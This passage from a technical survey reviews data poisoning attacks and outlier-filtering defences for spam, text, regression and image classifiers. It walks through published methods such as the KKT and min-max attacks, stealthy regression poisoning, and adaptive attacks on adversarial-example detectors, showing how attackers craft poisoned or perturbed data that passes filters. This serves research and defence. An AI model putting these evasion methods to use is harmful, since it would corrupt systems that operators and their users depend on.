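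Suppose legitimate emails have a mean of $(0,0)$ and spam has a mean of $(4,0)$. A sphere of radius 10 around the legitimate mean accepts a record at $(4,0)$ labelled legitimate, even though it sits on the spam mean. A slab that extends two units either side of the legitimate mean, measured along the line between the two means, rejects this record but accepts one at $(0,50)$, which the sphere rejects. Defenders therefore use the two filters together.

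The sphere filter is weaker when the data has many columns. If a dataset had $d$ independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, honest records would lie about $\sqrt d$ from their mean, which is 28 for 784 columns and 299 for 89,527. The radius has to be at least that large, or the filter would delete most honest records. An honest record's distance from the mean comes from small deviations across many columns, but an attacker can put the whole distance into the few columns that change the model most.

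Koh and colleagues add three filters. The nearest-neighbour filter applies the k-nearest-neighbour distance to the pool, with $k=5$. The singular-value filter works much like the backbone detector, using enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared size. The training-loss filter trains a model on the whole pool, including the poison, and then deletes the records that this model fits worst.

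### A limit on the damage from any poison that passes

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate a limit that holds for every set of poisoned records the filter accepts, which they call a certificate. Let $D_c$ be a set of $n$ honest records, $D_p$ a set of $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, $F$ the set of records the filter accepts, and $L(\theta;D)$ the total loss of model $\theta$ on dataset $D$.

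They start from the average loss on new data, which is close to the average loss on $D_c$ if there are enough honest records. Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned records' losses can only increase the total. The defender picks the $\theta$ that makes this total smallest and the attacker picks the poison that makes it largest, which gives

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

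Computing $M$ directly would mean searching over all sets of poison. But if the attacker could choose *after* seeing $\theta$, the value could only go up, and the attacker's best choice would be simple: $\epsilon n$ copies of the one accepted record with the highest loss. Therefore

$$M\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\Big[\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

Any model $\theta$ gives a valid upper limit on the trained model's loss. If some model has an average loss of 0.03 on honest records and a loss of at most 0.2 on every record the filter accepts, poison amounting to 30% of the honest data cannot push the trained model's loss above $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$.

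The algorithm finds a low limit by repeatedly picking the worst accepted record for the current $\theta$ and then adjusting $\theta$ to reduce the bracketed expression. The records it picks also form an attack. For a convex loss such as the hinge loss, the damage from this attack approaches the limit as the dataset grows, so on a large dataset the limit is close to the worst damage an attacker could do.

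The certificate assumes that the filter deletes no honest records that matter to the model. It also requires clean data to compute the loss on $D_c$ and to fix $F$. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system, whose operator would presumably not have a clean copy of the data.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests the sphere and slab filters using the true class means. On the two image datasets, none of the paper's attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limits on the error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even with the true means. The paper attributes the difference to IMDB's many irrelevant columns, which enlarge the accepted region without moving the classes further apart.

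When the filters instead computed the means from the poisoned pool, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker placed almost all the poison at one point, which shifted a class mean. This rotated the line along which the slab filter measures distance, so that point could lie far on the wrong side of the other class and still pass the filter.

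Smaller amounts of poison did much less harm, and the image datasets stayed certifiably safe with up to 5% poison. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the two classes are the same size, the radius is fixed and the attacker puts all the poison on the edge of one class. The distance that class's mean can move, measured in radii, is then the ratio of poisoned to honest records in the class, as with Kloft and Laskov's detector. Poison equal to 3% of all the honest data can move the mean by 0.06 radii, and poison equal to 30% can move it by 0.6 radii.

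### Why a tight group of poisoned records looks normal

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add only 3% poison, or about 124 emails for Enron. Each filter learns from the whole pool and discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker knows the honest training data, the test data and the training method but may not know which filter the company uses, so an attack counts as successful only if it raises the error under all five filters.

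Submitting near-identical records defeats the nearest-neighbour filter. In a group of six copies, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so it gets the lowest possible score however far the group lies from all other emails. Other density tests fail for the same reason if they are fitted to the pool. The local outlier factor compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours, and a copy's neighbours are other copies in equally dense surroundings. In a kernel density estimate, 124 kernels in one place raise the estimated density there, so records in that place look common.

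The singular-value and training-loss filters are also vulnerable to groups of copied records. A large enough group can shift one of the main directions of the data towards itself, so less of each copy lies outside those directions. Training also tends to fit a group more closely than a lone record, because a single adjustment to $\theta$ lowers the loss on every copy.

Koh and colleagues prove that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, concentrating the poisoned records at a few points need not make them less harmful, provided the filter's accepted region for each class is fixed and convex. If some set of poisoned records leads the defender to parameters $\hat\theta$, an equally small set at just two locations, one per class, leads to the same $\hat\theta$. With the hinge loss, for example, each poisoned record that contributes to the loss pushes $\theta$ in the direction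 $yx$, so a hundred such records of one class have the same combined effect as a hundred copies of their average. Because the accepted region is convex, the filter accepts the average if it accepts the originals.

Copies do not help against the sphere and slab filters, because 3% of the records can barely move the class means. The attacker therefore writes these filters into the optimisation as constraints:

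$$\max_{D_p}\;L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|=\epsilon\,|D_c|,\quad D_p\subseteq F,\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

$F$ changes whenever the poison changes, so in principle the attacker should recompute it after every step. But on Enron, fixing $F$ from the clean data reduced the error the attacker caused by only a few percentage points.

### Three ways to find the poison

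The optimisation is hard because the poison affects the test loss only through $\hat\theta$, and finding $\hat\theta$ requires training a model. The influence attack estimates how a small change to one poisoned record $\tilde x$ would alter the trained model and hence the test loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde x}=-\,g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

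Here $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the test data, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attack moves $\tilde x$ slightly in the direction that increases the test loss, replaces it with the nearest point that the sphere and slab filters accept, retrains the model, and repeats. Each round involves $H^{-1}$, which made the attack too slow for IMDB.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts from the result instead. The attacker first picks decoy parameters $\theta_d$, a bad model that the defender might plausibly learn. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues trained models on the honest data plus copies of test records with flipped labels. They then looked for poison that would make training stop at $\theta_d$. Training stops where the gradients cancel, so with one location per class the problem is

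$$\min_{\tilde x_+,\,\tilde x_-,\,\epsilon_+,\,\epsilon_-}\big\|\,g_c+\epsilon_+\nabla\ell(\theta_d;\tilde x_+,1)+\epsilon_-\nabla\ell(\theta_d;\tilde x_-,-1)\,\big\|^2$$

where $g_c$ is the average gradient of the honest records at $\theta_d$, the shares $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ add up to $\epsilon$, and both points must pass the filters. With 3% poison, the average gradient of the poisoned records has to be about 33 times as large as $g_c$ and point the opposite way. For the hinge loss and a fixed split between the classes, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly. The attacker can also require both points to have a low loss under $\theta_d$, so that they pass the training-loss filter if the defender's model ends up near the decoy.

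The min-max attack adapts the algorithm behind the certificate, which keeps adding the accepted record with the highest loss under the current model. On its own, this tends to choose records that a model trained with only 3% poison never learns to fit. Their loss stays high, and the training-loss filter removes them. Koh and colleagues therefore choose each record by solving

$$\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\theta_d;x,y)\le 0.25$$

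Each poisoned record has a high loss under the current model but a low loss under the decoy, so it draws training towards the decoy. Without the requirement of low loss under the decoy, the attack raised the Enron error to only 10.0% under the training-loss filter.

Word counts in emails must be whole numbers, so all three attacks round them at random when applied to text. A count of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This rounding scatters the copies and moves them away from the class mean. To compensate, the attacks limit the expected distance after rounding and submit each rounded email two or three times.

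With 3% poison and $F$ fixed from the clean data, the lowest errors that any of the five filters achieved were as follows:

| Attack | Enron error (2.9% clean) | IMDB error (11.9% clean) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had little effect on MNIST-1-7, as the certificates had predicted. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters would have made no difference, because the attacks passed them easily. The sphere filter was essential, because without it an attacker can place records arbitrarily far away.

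Koh and colleagues tried several earlier attacks, and none got past the filters. The usual gradient-based attack did not raise the error on Enron above 10%, even after the researchers added a step to keep its poisoned records inside the sphere and slab.

The new attacks were also weaker when the attacker misjudged how the defender would train the model. If the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or stopped after one pass over the data, the training-loss filter removed much more of the poison. The attacks still worked against the other four filters.

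### A study in which filtering worked

Earlier in 2018, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They fitted a separate outlier test for each class on a small set of trusted records and used these tests to clean the untrusted data. They tried several tests, including nearest-neighbour distances and the local outlier factor, mostly with thresholds that keep 90%, 95% or 99% of trusted records.

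On Spambase, a set of emails described by 54 terms, 20% poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the nearest-neighbour test at the 99% threshold, the error was 11.4% regardless of the amount of poison. On images of ones and sevens, 20% poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the test reduced it to 7.0%. The local outlier factor was slightly better than the other tests on Spambase but the worst on the images, where the error was still 15.5% at the 90% threshold. Paudice and colleagues suspect that density is too hard to estimate with 784 features.

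Their attacker maximised the classifier's error and could use any value within each column's permitted range. In this setting, a poisoned record usually does more damage the further it is from the honest ones, so the optimisation pushes records towards the edge of the range. In a two-column example, the most damaging point lay on the boundary of the allowed box, far from the honest points with its label. An outlier test finds such records easily. The attacks of Koh and colleagues also maximise error, but they use only records that pass the filters.

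A less damaging attack in the same study was harder to catch. When the attacker only flipped the labels of randomly chosen Spambase emails, 20% poison raised the error to 18.0%, and filtering reduced it to 14.9%. The filter undid a little under half of the damage, compared with nearly all of it for the optimised attack. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability, and that researchers should account for detectability when designing the attacks they test.

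The two studies also used different reference data, and Paudice and colleagues' choice helps the defender. A group of copies looks normal only if the copies count as one another's neighbours. If the test measures distance to trusted records alone, submitting more copies does not improve any copy's score. The attacker would have to place each poisoned record near a trusted one, which Koh and colleagues' experiments did not require. Paudice and colleagues did not try an attacker who optimised against their test, so neither study shows how well trusted reference data would work against an informed attacker.

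The need for trusted data is also a drawback. On Spambase, the test learned from 200 trusted emails, as many as there were honest emails in the training set. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on those alone and ignore the pool. They considered it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough to stop an attacker without also deleting unusual honest records.

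### Removing duplicates and limiting influence

A defender could respond to concentrated poison by deleting repeated records. Koh and colleagues note that the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy, and that the rounding step on text already has a similar effect. Deleting near-duplicates as well would stop some of this, but unpoisoned emails also repeat. When Paudice and colleagues reduced each email in Spambase to the terms it contained and then removed duplicates, the dataset shrank from 4,601 records to 4,100, making it 11% smaller before any attack.

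Better outlier tests may not solve the problem either. Koh and colleagues doubt that even a perfect model of honest data would be enough, because an attacker can use individually plausible records to skew the statistics of many common distributions.

Another approach is to limit how far any group of records can move the model. If training minimised the number of errors directly, an attacker with a share $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the error on the training set, or about 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. The hinge loss lets the attacker add far more error because it has no upper limit. But minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, and bounded approximations can trap training in poor solutions that an attacker might exploit.

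Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a practical method of this kind. SEVER trains a model normally and calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most and scores each record by

$$s_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)^{\top}v\big)^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, SEVER draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, deletes the records above it and trains again. It stops when it no longer removes anything.

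Poisoned records that push the model the same way are easier to detect because they create a large variance in that direction. Suppose the gradients of honest records have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, and a small share $\epsilon$ of poisoned gradients all lie at a distance $\Delta$ from the honest average in the same direction. They shift the overall average by $\epsilon\Delta$ and add about $\epsilon\Delta^2$ to the variance. To keep the added variance below roughly $\sigma^2$, the attacker must keep $\Delta$ below $\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$, which limits the shift to about $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$. With 1% poison, this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form, which does not get worse as the number of columns grows, provided the honest gradients are not too widely spread.

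On Enron with 1% poison, SEVER had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters tested. The error without poison was 3%, so the attack still more than doubled it. SEVER's guarantee probably does not cover this experiment. Ignoring constants, a logarithm and the scale of the gradients, the stated sufficient condition requires around $d/\epsilon$ records, which is about 500,000 for Enron, and the experiment used 4,137. The evaluation included strong attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to pass other filters. They suggested attacking SEVER itself as a next step.

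### Filtering since then

The attacks of 2017 and 2018 were designed to raise the overall error of linear models, and Koh and colleagues left open whether theirs would work on neural networks. The 2026 papers discussed here focus more on backdoors and on clean-label poison, whose labels a human expert would accept as correct. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), outlier removal is still a first line of defence, but clean-label poison and stealthy backdoors can look statistically ordinary and pass standard detectors. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), defenders repeatedly find a feature that separates poisoned from clean records, and attackers then add a constraint that suppresses it while keeping the harmful effect. Koh and colleagues, for example, constrained their poison's distance to the class mean.

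Even a filter with a high detection rate may leave enough poison for a backdoor. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tests a filter on recordings in which a sound such as a clap or a whistle acts as the trigger. In most of the tests, the filter removed over 98% of the poison, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings. But removing 99% of the poison still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply.

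A defender who relies on people to assemble a clean reference set may include poison in it. *SAGE* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned records whose features the attacker had altered but whose labels were intact. According to the same paper, filters that need no verified data tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

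*SAGE* proposes keeping the poisoned records that investigations uncover as well as the verified clean ones, and comparing new data with both. In 2018, Koh and colleagues had already objected to learning from labelled outliers, because an attacker has no reason to make new poison resemble earlier poison.

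## Regression on data from many suppliers and sensors

A regression model predicts a number, such as the right dose of a drug or the energy household appliances will use, whereas the classifiers in the previous section choose between labels such as spam and legitimate. Its training data often come from many suppliers or from networked sensors, and the company that pools them cannot vouch for every source.

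One dataset pooled from 59 contributors contains records of patients taking Warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and fail to prevent clots if it is too low. Each contributor supplied 1.7% of the records on average. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% poisoned records, or roughly one contributor's share. They made these by copying real records and moving the dose to the opposite end of the permitted range. Across seven kinds of model, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one typically fell by about a fifth.

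Doses at the end of the range are easy to notice. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who keeps poisoned records close to the honest ones and compensates by adding more of them. They poisoned as much as 45% of their training sets, whereas earlier studies rarely went above 20%. They argue that sensors often come from a few manufacturers and share the same flaws, so compromising many takes little more effort than compromising one. Such a high share is less plausible for the Warfarin pool, where an attacker would need to control about 24 contributors of average size to reach 40%.

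### Small shifts in the target

In a two-class task, an attacker can change a record's columns gradually but can only flip its label, whereas in regression the attacker can also shift the target by any amount because it is a number.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) measured how much the choice of target price affects a poisoning attack. They attacked a house price model with 20% poisoned data, with all prices scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mirroring the real prices, so that 0.3 became 0.7, produced a mean squared error of 0.054, while moving each price to the farther end of the scale produced 0.172. The strongest attack adjusted the prices and the other columns together and reached 0.369, but only when it also used separate validation data to measure the damage.

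Many small shifts in the targets can bias a regression as much as a few large ones. Suppose poisoned records make up a share $p$ of the training set, have the same mix of column values as the honest records, and have targets that are $\delta$ too high. A linear model fitted by least squares then predicts $p\delta$ too high everywhere. Shifting 2% of the targets by 10 units and shifting 20% of them by one unit both raise every prediction by 0.2. If honest targets usually lie about one unit from their predictions, an outlier test can easily find the records shifted by 10 units but not those shifted by one.

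### Balancing damage against the risk of detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the same two-level set-up as Koh and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the poison and the defender then trains on all the data. Instead of requiring the poison to pass particular filters, they subtract a penalty for the risk of detection:

$$\max_{D_p}\;\alpha\,L(w^*;D_{\text{val}})-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*=\arg\min_w L(w;D_c\cup D_p)$$

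The first term is the trained model's error on clean validation data, where $w^*$ denotes the model's weights, and $R$ is the risk of detection. $D_c$ and $D_p$ are again the honest and the poisoned records. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and at lower values stealth matters more. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so $R$ is based only on a general expectation that defenders reject records with large errors.

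Let $e$ be the distance of a poisoned target from the prediction of a model trained on clean data, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the honest records' distances. For a single record, the risk is proportional to

$$(e-\sigma)^2\,(e+\sigma)^2$$

This risk is zero when a record lies one $\sigma$ above or below the prediction, and it grows steeply further out. A penalty on distance alone would move the poisoned records onto the clean model's line, where they do no harm. For a batch of records, the formula averages each factor over the batch and then multiplies the averages, so the risk is zero only if all the records lie one $\sigma$ above the line or all lie one $\sigma$ below it.

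The two aims have different scales, since the damage is a squared error and the risk is a product of two squared errors. Without a correction, changing $\alpha$ gave the attacker little control. In a synthetic example, the poisoned records were extreme outliers at $\alpha=1$ but already lay among the honest ones at $\alpha=0.6$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide each aim by a reference value. For the $i$-th batch, the attacker maximises

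$$\alpha\,\frac{L(w_i;D_{\text{val}})}{L(w_{i-1};D_{\text{val}})}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{R}{R_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first fraction is the error with this batch divided by the error before it, so 1.2 means the batch raised the error by 20%. $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the highest risk that any batch reaches when the attacker ignores detection. Because both aims are on a relative scale, the records move gradually from outliers to inliers as $\alpha$ falls, and a given $\alpha$ means roughly the same thing on different datasets.

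The attack builds poisoned records from copies of honest ones. It trains the model for a few dozen steps, works backwards through them to calculate how each poisoned value affected the result, and changes the records' column values and targets to improve the attacker's score. It repeats this 50 to 150 times, depending on the dataset and model, then leaves that batch unchanged and starts on the next.

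### TRIM and Proda

Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM, which requires the number $n$ of honest records. TRIM first fits a model to $n$ records chosen at random. It then repeatedly measures the model's error on every record in the pool and refits the model to the $n$ records with the smallest errors, until the error on the kept records stops changing. Poisoned records may remain, but only if they lie close to the fitted model, where they should do little harm.

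TRIM has a guaranteed error bound if it finds the best possible subset, which it may not. Let $q$ be the ratio of poisoned to honest records. The bound is that, on at least a share $1-q$ of the honest records, TRIM's mean squared error is at most $1/(1-q)$ times the loss of a model trained on clean data. For $q=0.2$, the error is at most 1.25 times that loss on at least 80% of the honest records. If poison makes up 45% of the training set, $q$ is 0.82, so the error can be up to 5.5 times that loss, and even this bound is guaranteed for only 18% of the honest records.

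In the 2018 experiments, which used up to 20% poison, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the clean model's. Older methods sometimes increased the error of a poisoned model. Huber regression, which limits the influence of outliers by letting the penalty for large errors grow linearly instead of quadratically, more than tripled it on house prices.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, proposed Proda, which relies on finding a small group of records with no poison in it. Proda draws many random groups of $g$ records and fits a model to each. For each model, it keeps the $n$ records in the whole pool that lie closest to it and fits the model again. It then chooses the set with the smallest error. If poison makes up a share $p$ of the pool, the number of groups needed is

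$$b=\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-p)^g\big)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted chance that every group contains poison. A group needs at least one more record than there are columns, because fewer records cannot determine a linear model.

Both defences depend on an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. When Wen and colleagues put 20% poison into house price data, the error was 0.10 without a defence, 0.005 with Proda set for 20%, and 0.075 with Proda set for 10%. They recommend assuming a high share, since in their results this only added computing time. But 0.005 is well below the 0.03 they report for clean data, probably because they measured how well the model fitted the records that Proda kept. Discarding honest records that are hard to predict automatically lowers that error. Müller and colleagues measured TRIM's error on separate test data and found that it rose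 when the estimate was too high as well as when it was too low. Their version, iTrim, searches for the right share.

### When a defence is worse than none

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their attack on four datasets, with poison making up between 0 and 45% of the training set. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data and reported each defence's gain:

$$\text{gain}=100\times\frac{\text{error without defence}-\text{error with defence}}{\text{error without defence}}$$

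A negative gain means that the operator would have done better to train on the poisoned data as they were.

| Dataset | Training records | Columns | Groups Proda needs at 40% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | about 31 million |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | about 14,700 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | about 68,000 |

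Without a defence, attackers who ignored detection caused the largest error, and the error fell as attackers put more weight on stealth. Even against attackers who ignored detection, some defences helped only at low poison levels, such as below 15%, and did harm above that. At $\alpha=0.1$, where stealth dominates, most defences had negative gains. Huber regression did badly on every dataset except appliance energy. The attack also worked on small neural networks trained on the loan and heart disease data. The networks had larger errors than the linear models, and the defences generally helped them less on the loan data.

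The settings were unfavourable to some of the defences. TRIM, Proda and SEVER (the gradient-based filter from the previous section) always rejected 40% of the records. With 10% poison, this discards at least a third of the honest data. Yet these three usually did best at low poison levels, so losing honest records cannot alone explain why they failed at high ones. Proda also used groups of only five records to save time, which is too few for any of these datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of groups it would need at the minimum valid size, with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. On the loan data, no computer could process that many. Wen and colleagues had tested Proda on only three to eight columns of each dataset.

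TRIM can do harm even when it rejects exactly the right number of records. Suppose honest targets are normally distributed around the true line with standard deviation $\sigma$, and 40% of the records are poisoned and lie one $\sigma$ above the line, where the detection risk is zero. Without a defence, the fitted line is 0.4$\sigma$ too high, and the mean squared error on new data rises by 16%. Each poisoned record is then 0.6$\sigma$ from the fitted line, while 58% of the honest ones are further away, most of them below it. TRIM removes mainly these honest records, so the next line is higher still. The line settles about 0.94$\sigma$ too high, where the error is 88% above the clean level and the gain is −62%. Under the same assumptions, but with 10% of records poisoned and 10% rejected, the error rises by about 3% with TRIM and 1% without it.

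The same thing happened in a synthetic example that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues plotted. TRIM rejected several honest records and none of the poisoned ones, and its line ended up further from the line fitted to clean data than the line fitted without a defence did.

### BayesClean

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, does not need an estimate of the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted mean $\mu$ and a variance

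$$s^2=\text{estimated noise}+x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights. BayesClean accepts targets near the mean, flags those further away for inspection, and rejects those beyond a second threshold. The thresholds were 0.5$s$ and 1.5$s$, but the experiments rejected the flagged records too, so only the inner band counted. Poison that disagrees with the honest data can increase the estimated noise and widen the band, which makes the filter more cautious about rejecting honest records.

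The fixed threshold still largely determines how much data the filter discards. If honest errors are normally distributed, only 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, so BayesClean would reject about 62% of a clean dataset. The paper's formula also differs from its written description of the rule. The formula accepts a record if $|y|\le|\mu+0.5s|$, which does not measure distance from the mean. With $\mu=-2$ and $s=1$, it rejects a record whose target equals the mean. The formula may be a misprint, and it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

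In a synthetic test, TRIM began to miss poisoned records at about 24% poison even though it was given their number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean was about as good as the other defences when there was little poison and the attacker did not try to avoid detection. It beat most of them once poison exceeded 20 to 30% of the data, including when the attacker did try to avoid detection. DUTI, which uses a small trusted set to find harmful records, also did well except on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records for 13 columns. On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but the researchers concluded from negative gains that networks are harder to defend.

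Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about BayesClean. If the rule is read as a distance from the mean, the earlier calculation suggests that such an attacker could do well. When the poison lies one $\sigma$ above the true line, BayesClean rejects all of it, but also two thirds of the honest records. The remaining honest records lie around the shifted line, so the new fit is still 0.37$\sigma$ too high, compared with 0.40$\sigma$ without a defence. If the attacker lowers the poison to 0.7$\sigma$, all of it passes, and the line ends up 0.56$\sigma$ too high, twice as far off as the same poison would leave it with no filter.

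## Density and Mahalanobis detectors on image classifiers

Researchers have studied outlier tests at scoring time most closely on image classifiers. This setting strongly favors the defender, who sees the whole image, has thousands of clean images as reference data and can inspect every layer of the network. The attacker starts from a clean image and changes its pixels slightly until the network gives it a different label.

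Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used the full MNIST set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Their basic attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|^2+c\,\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, called a logit, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The second term falls until $Z_t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. The attacker tries different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that works.

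An attacker who ignores the detector tries only to fool the classifier, while an informed attacker also adds a term for the detector's score to the attack's objective. Because the informed attacker nearly always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner judged a detector mainly by how much it increased the change the attacker had to make to the image.

### Density, batches and principal components

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) proposed a kernel density estimate on the outputs $\phi(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer. If the network labels an image $t$, the test compares the image with the set $X_t$ of training images of that class:

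$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{r\in X_t}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(r)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Carlini and Wagner print the exponent without its minus sign, which would give the most distant images the highest density. The original paper combined this test with a second one that uses dropout, randomly switching off parts of the network to check whether the prediction stays the same. It reported a ROC-AUC of 0.9 or more in some cases for the combination. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the density test was meant to detect images far from their class, and the dropout test was meant to detect images in regions where the network is unsure.

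The density test detected Carlini and Wagner's basic attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. This can happen because the test measures density within the class that the network predicts. A change that moves $\phi(x)$ towards the features of typical images of class $t$ can therefore both make the network predict $t$ and pass the test.

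To beat the test on MNIST, the informed attacker added the penalty

$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log\text{KDE}(x')-m,\;0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log\text{KDE}$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the crafted image looks more typical than half of the training set. The attack worked, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, measured as straight-line distance between the images, and people could begin to notice it. The attacker didn't need the defender's reference data either. An estimate built from a separate 5% of the training data worked equally well. That attacker still had data of the same kind as the defender's, which a feature party in a vertical system may lack.

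*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that maximum mean discrepancy detects crafted images with high confidence, even in small batches. Carlini and Wagner tried the test on images from their own attack and found no significant difference in a batch of 100 MNIST images or in one of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that statistical tests would need substantial modification to detect such images. Their experiment covers one approximation of one test, so a better similarity function might still find a difference.

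Three detectors used principal components. The first looked for unusual weight on the components that explain the least variance, and it found a lot on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images, which are almost always blank in clean digits. The last 74 of the 784 components, which mostly describe those border pixels, explained less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, so almost any mark on the border stood out. An attacker can avoid detection by changing only the leading components. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, there was no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

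The second approach trained the classifier itself on a few leading principal components. With 25 of them, an attacker needed changes nearly three times as large as with all 784, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool. The third approach applied a series of tests to the principal components of inner layers. It had caught 80% of the adversarial examples from an older attack with no false alarms, but against the newer attack its first stage caught 62% on MNIST at a false-alarm rate of 37%.

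| Detector | Attacker who ignores it | Average change an informed attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on crafted images (two versions) | MNIST: catches about 98% | MNIST: 2.26 and 2.31, up from 2.05 |
| Second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10: catches 81% at 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81, up from 2.05 |
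| Dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.68, up from 2.05; CIFAR-10: 1.1, about five times as large |
| Blurring the image first | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase |

### Mahalanobis distance inside the network

A year later, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the density estimate with Mahalanobis distance. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of each class in a layer's outputs, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the scatter of images around their own class means. An image's outlier score is its distance to the nearest class:

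$$s(x)=\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues justified the shared covariance by the form of the network's last layer. If the features $\phi(x)$ of every class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the log-odds between any two classes are linear in $\phi(x)$, as in a standard softmax classifier. It doesn't follow that a network trained with softmax produces normally distributed features, and they say only that it might. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the network's own prediction.

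The full detector adds two steps. It first moves each incoming image slightly in the direction that lowers its score, which separated normal from abnormal images more clearly in the experiments. It then takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers. A logistic regression sets the weights from examples of honest and crafted images, so the defender needs some attacks to train on, and the detector is partly a classifier of known attacks.

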